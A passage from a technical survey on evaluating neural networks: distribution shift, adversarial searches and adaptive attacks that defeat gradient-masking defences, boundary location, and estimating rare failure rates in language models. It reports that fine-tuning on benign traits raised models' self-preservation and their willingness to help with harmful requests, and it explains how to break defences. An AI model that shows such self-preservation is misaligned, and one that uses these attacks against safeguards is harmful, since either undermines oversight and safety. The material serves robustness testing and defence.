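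Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted test also does unexpectedly well on another. They measured ordinary accuracy and accuracy on each shifted test repeatedly during training. For each shifted test, they fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy from ordinary accuracy, then subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy. If these differences are correlated between two tests, the tests' accuracies move together for reasons other than ordinary accuracy. The correlation was strongly positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ from one model to another. Larger models didn't show a clearer pattern.

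This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' findings, because Boglioni and colleagues removed the part of the relation that ordinary accuracy explains. Ordinary accuracy may predict much of a model's performance under mild shifts, but the remainder is specific to the model and the test. The language result covers only one task, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had seen some of the test sentences in their original training.

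### Shifts in behavioural traits

For a chat model, developers also care about dispositions, such as how readily it flatters or seeks power. Training that targets one disposition can change others in situations the training examples didn't cover. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for 24 such traits in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before chat training) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

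They strengthened one trait at a time with a written instruction placed before the conversation (a system prompt), eight examples in the prompt, further training (fine-tuning) on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Not every method was possible on every model. Another language model then scored the answers to at least 100 questions for each trait. On average, the side effects on other traits were about a quarter as large as the effect on the target trait.

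The next table shows how well various methods predicted the side effects of fine-tuning on examples. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering from most negative to most positive and 0 means no relation.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
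| The average side effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| A forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

The average side effect predicts the side effects of strengthening a particular trait as well as a system prompt for that trait does, even though the average contains no information about the trait. Much of the predictable change is therefore a general drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift closely followed the difference between the chat model and its base version (a correlation of 0.88), which suggests that almost any further training partly undoes the earlier chat training.

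Some harmless-looking training raised worrying traits in all three models. Fine-tuning on examples of cooperation raised the models' willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. Examples in which the model claims to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, and examples of rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

These are the largest effects from a search over many pairs of traits, with one training run for each combination, so their true size may be smaller. Qwen3.5-9B also became more willing to help with harmful requests after training on other traits, by 0.56 on average, so part of the effect of cooperation may be general drift. The examples may also carry hints of other traits. Even so, the safest course is to repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning, as Hunter and colleagues recommend. A system prompt can give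 a quick first indication of which traits to look at.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

To interpret a shifted test, the evaluator has to know that its inputs are out-of-distribution. If the training set is modest in size, a classifier like Kang and colleagues' can compare it with the test set. They note that if the test set consists of one common type of training image, the classifier easily distinguishes it from the full training set and gives a high score, even though the network has seen many such images.

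The training text of a large language model is too big for anyone to read, and developers often keep it secret, so it is hard to tell whether an input is far from it. Almost any ordinary sentence may have a near copy in the training text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple computer-written stories, which should contain practically no typing errors. The model read the text letter by letter, so an error couldn't change how the text was split into tokens. The researchers then put one error into each of a chosen share of the words, so they knew that the inputs were out-of-distribution and how strong the shift was.

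They examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. When every word contained an error, the number of active features was nearly 30% higher than for clean text, and it rose almost in proportion to the share of errors. Their energy score combines this with the autoencoder's accuracy:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

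Here x is the activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and s is the median squared error on training text. zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active. The score is high when the reconstruction is poor or when rare features are strongly active. When half the words contained errors, the mean score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. When 20% of the words contained errors, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the method would miss many mildly shifted inputs.

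Even mild shifts can lower accuracy. Suresh and colleagues added the same kind of error to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. When 5% of the words contained errors, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano.

Another approach replaces the unknown training data with a reference set of acceptable inputs. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, collected about 40,000 harmless prompts, converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and flagged new prompts that were far from their nearest neighbours in the set. On one benchmark of offensive posts, a threshold that caught 95% of the posts flagged 2.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

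However, the offensive posts and the harmless prompts came from different sources, so the detector may partly have recognised the style of each source. Its results on harmless prompts that sound harmful are more reassuring, because it wrongly flagged 75% fewer of them than traditional methods did.

The choice of distance measure affects how well distance separates toxic texts from safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. When they used straight-line distance from the average safe text, a random toxic text was farther away than a random safe one 73% of the time. This rose to 94% when they gave more weight to directions in which safe texts vary little.

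The point with the highest probability density can be unlike all the data. A normal distribution is densest at its centre, but in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, almost every draw lies between 30 and 34 units from the centre, so the draws form a hollow shell around it. Ganguly and colleagues found that the vectors for safe prompts form a shell of this kind.

A network doesn't necessarily fail on an unfamiliar input, whichever measure of unfamiliarity the evaluator uses. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared 50 networks that identify vehicles in radar images. It tested whether networks that "recognised" more of the shifted images, judging by their internal activations, also classified more of them correctly. The correlation was statistically significant on only one of the datasets, and even there it was between 0.30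 and 0.36. An evaluator can use a detector of unfamiliar inputs to choose what to test, but still has to check the network's answers to find out whether it fails.

### Varying the kind and the strength of shift

A test on shifted inputs has at least two settings, the kind of change and its strength, and an evaluator who alters both at once can't tell which one caused a failure. In the small example, the input's mean can rise or fall, or its standard deviation can grow. The table shows the probability of an unsafe output as each change gets stronger.

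| Strength s | Mean rises by s | Mean falls by s | Standard deviation grows to 1 + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.6% | below 0.001% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | below 0.001% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 30.9% | below 0.001% | 19.1% |

Widening the spread is the most dangerous change at strengths 1 and 2, but raising the mean is more dangerous at strength 3. Lowering the mean makes the inputs as unfamiliar as raising it does, but makes the network safer. No single row or column shows all of this.

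The evaluator first lists the changes that could occur in use, such as a new camera, new users, bad weather or spelling errors. The list should include at least one test that breaks any suspected shortcut, such as photos of camels on grass. For a fine-tuned chat model, it should also include traits that the training didn't target.

For each kind, the evaluator chooses a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the network, such as degrees of rotation or the share of words with errors. The strengths should start at zero, go somewhat beyond what is likely in use, and lie closest together at the mild end, where accuracy can fall fastest. For example, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MMLU was 82.1% with no spelling errors, 74.9% with errors in 5% of the words and 68.8% with errors in 75%. An evaluator who had tested only 0% and 75% and drawn a straight line between them would have expected a loss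 of 0.9 points at 5%, but the actual loss was about 7 points.

Only the strength of the shift should change along the curve. The proportion of inputs in each class, for example, should stay the same, because a shifted set with more of the difficult classes lowers accuracy for a reason unrelated to the shift. The results on tissue images also show that one trained network may not represent others of the same design, so a developer who plans to retrain should test several training runs. If the evaluator draws the inputs for each strength at random, the 3/n bound applies to each point of the curve separately.

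At each strength of shift, the evaluator records the failure rate, the model's confidence and, where possible, a score for how unfamiliar the inputs are. Plotting these together shows whether confidence falls or unfamiliarity rises before failures increase. The report should include every curve in full and mark the strength at which the failure rate first exceeds the acceptable level. Averaging over all kinds of shift would hide a result like OPT's on PAWS. If there isn't time to test every combination, it is usually better to test fewer inputs at each point than fewer kinds of shift, because good results on one kind are weak evidence about another.

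## Searching for failures and locating the boundary

Tests on shifted inputs cover only the kinds of change that someone thought to list, and random draws seldom land in a small unsafe region. An adversarial search uses earlier results to choose each new input, so it can reach such a region in far fewer runs. Once the evaluator has one input that fails and one that doesn't, a few more runs can locate the boundary between them.

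### Setting up a search

The evaluator first states which inputs the search may use. For an image classifier, these are usually all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the test picture's by more than ε, on the assumption that such small changes don't alter what the picture shows. For a malware detector, they may include any altered version of a malicious file that still does its harm, since an attacker can change the file that freely. For a controller, they may be all the starting situations that a simulator accepts.

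The search also needs an objective, a number that shows how close an input is to failing. The margin is a natural choice. If fₖ(x) is the score for class k and t is the correct class, the margin is

m(x) = fₜ(x) − max fₖ(x),

where the maximum is over all classes except t. It turns negative when another class takes the lead. Many searches use the training loss instead.

Searching with either objective finds failures, but not necessarily the closest one. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran a loss-based search on one picture, limited to changes of length 0.5, and found a misclassified picture 0.494 away. When they minimised the distance directly, they found a boundary point only 0.178 away. For another picture, the closest boundary point was 2.14 away, so a search limited to 0.5 would have found no failure and would not have shown how far away the boundary was.

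The optimiser picks the next input. Gradient methods such as PGD are usually the most efficient. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), they generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images with changes of up to 8/255, while gradient-free methods may need more than 100,000 runs of the network. Some gradient-free methods need only the network's final answer. They start from an input that already fails and move it towards the original for as long as it keeps failing.

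Any of these methods can stall, so evaluators restart the search from random points, typically ten or more. Each search also needs enough steps. If doubling the number of steps reveals more failures, the shorter search stopped too early. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated a published 10-step test with 100 steps, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 0%.

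Pintor and colleagues also found an error in the PGD programs of the four most popular attack libraries. The programs returned the last input they tried, even when the network had misclassified an earlier one but not the last. In the original test of one defence, the search found a misclassified picture and then discarded it in 23% of cases.

The standard attack set AutoAttack avoids some of these choices by fixing the settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), one of many recent papers to use AutoAttack, lists its four searches: two versions of PGD with different objectives, one that looks for the nearest boundary, and one that tries random changes without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if every search fails on it. Suppose one search defeats the network on 30 of 100 pictures and another defeats it on a different 30. Accuracy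 under attack is 70% for each search alone but 40% for the two combined.

### What a failed search proves

A confirmed failure proves that the network can fail, but not how often it does. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because it may have missed failures that exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy.

In the small example, f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x − 3), a gradient search starting at x = 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. Widening the allowed region doesn't change this. The table compares this search with two others for regions of different sizes around 0.

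| Largest allowed change | Gradient search from 0 | One random input | Gradient search from one random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 32.5% | 35% |
| 100 | 0% | 48.25% | 48.5% |

The figures are the chances of finding a failure. A random input is a failure only if it lands above 3.5, but a search can start anywhere above 3 and reach a failure by following the slope. When the largest allowed change is 4, it takes 23 random starts to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

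A defence called defensive distillation caused much the same problem in real classifiers. It drove the network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient calculation broke down, and its designers reported 95% accuracy under attack. When Pintor and colleagues took the gradient of the scores instead of the probabilities, accuracy fell to 1%. One of their automatic checks detects gradients of exactly zero and would flag the small example.

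### Signs that the search is at fault

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list results that a working search should not produce:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM finds more failures than a search with many steps. More steps should never make the result worse, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- Random sampling, or another method without gradients, finds failures that the gradient search misses.
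- A much larger allowed region brings no more failures. With no limit at all, a search should always succeed, if only by turning the input into a real example of another class.

The small example shows the last two signs. Some reported accuracies are also clearly impossible. If every pixel value may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed region, up to a size where the search always succeeds.

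These signs appear in published work. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that in the original test of the Sabre defence, accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The designers also had not tried any gradient-free search.

A search can miss failures without showing any of the usual warning signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence passed all the checks that Athalye and colleagues had suggested, but was still vulnerable to a search that averaged the gradient over many runs.

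An attack's smooth progress does not guarantee that a network is robust either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 pictures of clothing for each of several small networks. The adversarially trained networks differed substantially in accuracy under attack, even though their loss rose in much the same way and successive gradients were about equally well aligned. The number of steps before the answer changed was a better guide to which network was more robust.

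A more direct check is to plant failures and see whether the search finds them. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that a failure is certain to exist near every test input, then runs the search on the altered network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) applied this check to the search the defence's designers had used. That search found the planted failure only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

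### Designing the search against the defence

Many defences for image classifiers make the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary, which is known as gradient masking. A standard search then finds fewer failures, even though they are as close to the original inputs as before. To test such a defence fairly, the evaluator has to consider how it might be blocking the search and then design a search that still works.

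Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients. Redesigned searches for failures defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

One of their techniques deals with defences that clean up a picture before classifying it. Let g be the clean-up step and f the classifier. The step g may have no usable gradient, but it changes most pictures only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x and its rate of change is roughly 1. The search can therefore use

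∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The search runs the complete system to get the output and leaves out g only when computing the gradient. For defences that rely on random noise, it averages the gradient over many random draws.

Ordinary adversarial training with PGD produced a more robust network. The training doesn't mask gradients, and the network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 8/256.

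The defence that Zhang and colleagues studied combines several of these obstacles. It makes noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, takes a classification from each of several network layers, and merges the classifications with a special rule instead of a simple average. The table shows how accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with changes of up to 8/255, fell as they adapted the search.

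| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy that merges by simple averaging | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Also more averaging and a different objective | 11.3% |

The biggest drop came from attacking a more easily fooled copy of the network and testing the resulting pictures on the real one. None of the techniques was new. Another result that had encouraged the designers turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. When they let a search change a picture without limit, it drew recognisable features of the target class, as it often does with robust networks.

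*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen defences. The researchers read each defence's original paper for possible weaknesses, tested their guesses, and then designed a search based on the results. They found that all thirteen original tests had overstated robustness. Tests using fixed sets of known attacks have also overstated the robustness of safeguards for language models.

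### Checking a found failure

Mistakes can also make a search look more successful than it is. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, the search ran in stages, and a bug made each stage measure the allowed change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture. After k stages, a pixel value could have moved by k times the limit of 8/255, and some changes were ten times the limit. In the corrected version, the search saves its final pictures, and a separate program checks them against the original pictures and the original defence.

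A failure should also be repeatable. If the measurements are noisy, the worst result of a long search is partly due to chance. For example, if 64 inputs are equally safe and the noise is normally distributed, the worst-scoring input will on average look about 2.3 standard deviations less safe than it is. The evaluator has to measure that input again to find out how much of the apparent failure was noise.

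Shi, Liang and colleagues included such checks in *Where World Models Break* (August 2026). A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after given actions, so a robot can use it to plan ahead. The researchers searched for starting conditions under which the predictions go badly wrong. They allowed only legal conditions, meaning positions, goals and actions that the environment accepts in normal use.

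The main test environment was PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Each search could try 64 of the 12,016 legal conditions. With random search, 10.9% of attempts exceeded a preset error score. The rate was 40.6% for a search guided by a statistical model of the errors seen so far, and 54.7% for the paper's own method, which also varies one setting at a time around the worst cases. The gap between the two guided searches may be due to chance.

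After a search ended, its list of failures was frozen and some of them were tested again on random seeds the search had not used. On these seeds, 24 of the selected conditions had an average error score of 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the default start. The failures were therefore repeatable, but their average error was only about 11% higher than the default's.

A separate experiment tested fresh neighbourhoods, changing one setting at a time by one step and using new seeds. The average score was 1.252 around the eight worst conditions, 0.608 around middling ones and 0.546 around random ones. High errors thus extended over whole regions rather than isolated points.

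The most striking case came from another environment, TwoRooms, and involved no randomness. Changing only the starting position, to another legal one, raised the average error in the predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. Shi and colleagues used a second small network to read positions from the world model's internal numbers, and that network's own error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, far too little to explain the increase.

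### Bisection

With one safe input and one unsafe input, an evaluator can locate the boundary between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint. In the small example, f(0) = 1 is safe and f(6) = −5 is unsafe.

| Evaluation | x | f(x) | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 and 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −2 | 3 and 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3 and 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 0.25 | 3.375 and 3.75 |
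| 5 | 3.5625 | −0.125 | 3.375 and 3.5625 |

Each evaluation halves the interval, so its width after k evaluations is 6/2ᵏ. Thirteen evaluations would locate the boundary to within 0.001. The method uses only the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", so the flat gradient that made the search fail does not affect it.

In many dimensions, the evaluator bisects the straight line between two inputs a and b by testing points (1 − t)a + tb, with t between 0 and 1. This can improve on a search's result with few extra model evaluations. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's first picture, the line to the failure at 0.494 crossed the boundary much sooner, so bisection would have found a closer failure. The distance found this way is still only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

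Bisection finds only one crossing, even if the line crosses the boundary several times. It also can't start if both ends are safe, so it misses any crossings between them. Yousefzadeh and O’Leary drew lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in their test set, and 11% of the lines left the "ship" class and came back.

With a language model, the evaluator can bisect a numerical setting, such as the strength of a steering vector, although no text lies exactly halfway between two requests. Because the model's answers vary, each evaluation requires many samples, especially near the boundary, where the elicitation probability is close to the chosen level.

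### Exact pieces along a line

For a ReLU network, an evaluator can find every crossing on a line without sampling. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm called ExactLine that divides a line into the linear pieces of the network. Suppose the input to hidden unit i is qᵢ at one end of the line and rᵢ at the other. If the two have opposite signs, the unit switches at the fraction

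α = −qᵢ / (rᵢ − qᵢ)

of the way along. The algorithm calculates these points for the first layer, cuts the line there, and repeats the procedure for the next layer on each piece.

In the small example, the ReLU unit receives x − 3, which is −3 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 6, so it switches at α = 3/6, where x = 3. The output is 1 at both ends of the first piece, so that piece contains no boundary. On the second piece, the output falls linearly from 1 to −5 and reaches zero a sixth of the way along, so the boundary is at exactly x = 3.5.

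With l layers of d ReLU units each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to dˡ. In practice most units don't switch along a given line, and ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to one of the networks from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Bak and Tran studied. When they varied the distance to an intruder approaching head-on, the network's advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back within a short interval that evenly spaced samples had missed. They also found situations where the network advised a weak left turn towards an intruder behind the aircraft and to its left. These situations are worth testing in simulations of whole flights.

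The method covers every point on a line, but a line is a tiny part of a space with five inputs, let alone 3,072. Evaluators can examine more of the space by using many lines, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did with a grid of distances and angles. If the network has smooth activation functions, evaluators have to sample points along the line instead. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary chose the spacing between points using a bound on how fast the output could change.

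### Pairs on opposite sides

Another way to study the boundary is to collect pairs of similar inputs that should produce different behaviour, or that do. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020, which are pairs or small groups of such inputs for language tasks. People who know the task edit a test example slightly so that the correct answer changes, for instance by turning "a gripping story" into "a story that is never gripping" in a film review. A model that relies on the word "gripping" or on the film's title may get the original right and the edited version wrong.

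The evaluator should count how often the model gets an original and all its edited versions right. If a model scores 90% on the originals and 70% on the edited versions, it could get both right in anywhere from 60% to 70% of pairs.

In a contrast set, people decide where the boundary should be, and the test measures whether the model's outputs match. Frontier testing instead looks for where the system actually starts to fail. Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella's DeepJanus, also from 2020, searches for pairs of nearly identical inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. For a simulated self-driving car, the inputs are road shapes, and the car stays in its lane on one road but leaves it on the other. Many varied pairs outline the frontier. If every road along it has sharper bends than any real road, the car has a safety margin, but if some look like ordinary roads,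 it is likely to fail in use.

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that work on the activations of a larger, pretrained network. They moved each activation a limited distance towards the decision boundary and recorded whether the predicted class changed. On MNIST digits, the rate of class changes differed by 65 percentage points between two models whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point.

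They also measured how far the altered activation was from real examples of the new class. Some changes ended in regions with few such examples, so the nearest boundary crossing may not correspond to any realistic input. Such a crossing matters if an attacker can produce the input, but much less if the evaluator is concerned with ordinary use.

For chat models, near-miss requests serve as contrast sets. They are harmless but share words or themes with harmful ones. XSTest, a widely used collection, includes questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, alongside contrasting requests that a model should refuse.

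*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares detectors of harmful prompts on XSTest and seven other collections. Four stand-alone detectors scored between 80.6 and 93.9 out of 100 on XSTest. The score combines false alarms with missed harmful prompts, so it doesn't show which error a detector makes more often.

### Learning the boundary from simulations

When each test is a long simulation, evaluators can fit a statistical model to the results and use it to estimate the boundary. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* describes a tool of this kind at NASA. He, Yu and colleagues used it on a system that steers an aircraft down a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a simple controller uses those estimates to turn the front wheel.

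Each simulated run starts with chosen settings, such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The result is the aircraft's largest deviation from that line, and the run is safe if this deviation stays below a threshold. The tool divides the space of settings into parts, fits a simple formula in each, and updates the fit after every run. It chooses the next settings to test by how much the result would improve the fit, favouring those near the estimated safety boundary.

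A simple rule of this type picks the settings with the smallest |μ|/σ, where μ is the predicted margin and σ is the uncertainty of the prediction. For example, a predicted margin of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.4, while a predicted margin of 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.01 gives a ratio of 10. The first setting is further from the estimated boundary, but a run there is more useful because its outcome is less certain. The NASA tool uses a more elaborate rule with the same aim.

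The results gave the designers specific conditions to look at. The system usually succeeded between 9 am and 1 pm, but its success rate dropped sharply afterwards, when the wing cast a shadow on the runway. The network's training pictures were taken at 9 am. A simulated 10-pixel-wide speck of dirt on the lens made little difference in most positions but a large one near the horizon or the front wheel. The boundary for brightness and contrast was curved, so separate limits on each setting would have described it poorly.

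Simulated failures also need checking. One run that the tool counted as unsuccessful ended where it began because the engine had run out of fuel.

A learned boundary is only an estimate. If the early runs miss a small unsafe region, the model will predict that the region is safe, and a tool that favours runs near the estimated boundary may rarely test there. Evaluators can reserve some runs for areas that have had few. They can also check the final estimate by running new simulations on both sides of it.

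### What boundary measurements miss

The unsafe inputs may form several separate regions, and finding the edge of one gives no information about the others. Suppose the small network had a second ReLU unit and computed

f(x) − 2 max(0, −x − 4).

It would be unsafe above 3.5 and below −4.5. Bisection between 0 and 6 would give the same five results as before. The short "strong left" interval in the aircraft network is a real example of an isolated region.

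Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that they could connect any two correctly classified ships by a path of straight lines that never left the "ship" class. This shows that the ships they tested lie in one connected region. That region could still contain small pockets of other classes, because the paths pass through very little of it.

Distance to the boundary also depends on how the evaluator measures distance. Lee and colleagues define it as the smallest value of ρ(x, z) between an input x and any boundary point z, where ρ can be any metric. For example, two changes to a picture with 3,072 values might both reach the boundary, one by changing a single value by 0.5 and the other by changing every value by 0.01. The first change is slightly smaller in Euclidean length, at 0.5 compared with 0.55, but 50 times as big when measured by the largest change to any value.

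A network that is robust under one metric may be fragile under another. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against attacks that cap the largest change to any input value gives limited protection under other measures. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values considerably, though a person would barely notice. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing small rotations and shifts whenever a defence's developers claim it improves robustness in general.

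Finally, people may disagree about where the boundary should be. In the runway tests, raising the threshold for an acceptable deviation would have moved the boundary without changing the network. For photographs, Athalye and colleagues argue that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error, so they searched for images that the network would assign to a randomly chosen class instead of any wrong one.

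Reviewers can disagree about whether a chat model should answer a near-miss prompt. If three out of five would answer it, a refusal is not clearly a failure. The evaluator can keep the individual verdicts and report error rates separately for the prompts on which all the reviewers agree.

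## Estimating how often rare failures occur

After an adversarial search finds a failure, the evaluator still needs to know how often it will occur in use. If one answer in a million is harmful, a test of several thousand answers will probably contain no harmful ones, but a service that gives a billion answers a day will give about a thousand harmful ones daily. Random testing is too slow for such low rates, since by the 3/n bound, showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. Other methods need far fewer runs because they either make failures more common and correct for this afterwards, or extrapolate from milder cases.

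### Stating the probability

For language models, this work began with Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They define the task as estimating

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The evaluator has to specify the input distribution D, the network M, and a test C that gives 1 if the output has the property in question and 0 otherwise. In the small example, the network is f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x − 3) and the property is a negative output, which occurs when x is above 3.5. When D is centred on 0, p is 0.00023.

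If an evaluator draws n inputs at random, the typical relative error in the estimate of the true failure rate p is about 1/√(np). Reducing this error to 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which means 430,000 draws in the small example and 100 billion if p is one in a billion.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for the change. If d(x) is the probability density of x under D and q(x) is its density under the proposal, the estimate is

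p ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ C(M(xᵢ)) · d(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

For the small example, a suitable proposal is a normal distribution centred at 3.5, with the same standard deviation of 1. Half of its draws fail. The weight of a draw is

exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 3.5)²/2) = exp(6.125 − 3.5x).

Suppose the first four draws are 2.6, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.4. The first two are safe and contribute 0. The others contribute 0.00109 and 0.00009, so the average over all four is 0.00029, close to the true value. About 400 draws give a typical error of 10%.

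The weights can also be used to measure how much information the sample contains. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, 1,000 draws produce about 500 failures, but because their weights are unequal, they are only as informative as about 200 equally weighted failures. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the effective sample size is small and the estimate is unreliable.

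The effective sample size can be high even when the proposal misses some failures. Suppose the network were also unsafe below −3.5, so that the true failure rate was 4.7 in 10,000. The proposal centred at 3.5 produces a value below −3.5 less than once in 700 billion draws. Such a draw would have a weight of more than 95 million, so the estimate would still be correct on average over infinitely many runs. In practice, every run would give about 2.3 in 10,000, half the true rate, and the error would not be detectable from the sample.

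### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure in stages and needs no proposal. It does need a score s that rises as an input gets closer to failing. The evaluator sets levels L₁ to L_K, the last of which marks failure, and uses

Pr(s ≥ L_K) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁).

Each factor is large enough to estimate with an ordinary sample. In the small example, x can serve as the score, with levels at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Of 1,000 random inputs, about 67 exceed 1.5. The evaluator discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Each copy then takes many small random steps that keep it above 1.5 but otherwise preserve the original distribution. About 93 of the resulting inputs exceed 2.5. After another round of copying and stepping, about 37 exceed 3.5. The exact factors give

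0.0668 × 0.0930 × 0.0375 ≈ 0.00023.

If the steps make the copies nearly independent, the typical error with 1,000 inputs per level is about 22%. With 3,000 plain random draws, the error would be about 120%, and half of all samples of that size would contain no failure. Importance sampling has an error under 4%, but only because the evaluator already knew where to centre the proposal.

The output f looks like the natural score, but it equals 1 for every input below 3 and so can't rank those inputs. The first stage would have to jump straight to values above 3, which only one draw in 740 reaches, and a set of 1,000 draws has a 26% chance of containing none. (Activation plateaus could cause the same trouble in a language model.)

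### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton compared four methods on three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. Each model always chose the highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. They used eight input distributions, which drew most tokens independently from lists such as English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token.

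To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 model calls, in which even the most likely target token would appear less than once on average.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. Gradient sampling uses the gradient to see which input tokens push up the target's score, and makes those tokens more likely. It relies on a local linear approximation and treats each position in the text separately. The random-walk method changes one input token at a time and visits inputs in proportion to

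d(x) · exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the target's score and a lower T makes the walk favour high scores more strongly. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the resulting activations or scores, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the failure region. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. It pairs every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

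The pairing helps most when the event requires an unusual component and an equally unusual remainder. QLD then needs roughly 1/√p samples for an event with probability p, or about 32,000 if p is one in a billion. If the event depends on only one of the two parts, QLD is no better than random sampling.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true to the estimated probability. The table shows the averages over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving the same answer for every token, which is roughly what random sampling achieves at this budget.

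| Model | Best constant | Normal fit | QLD | Gradient sampling | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
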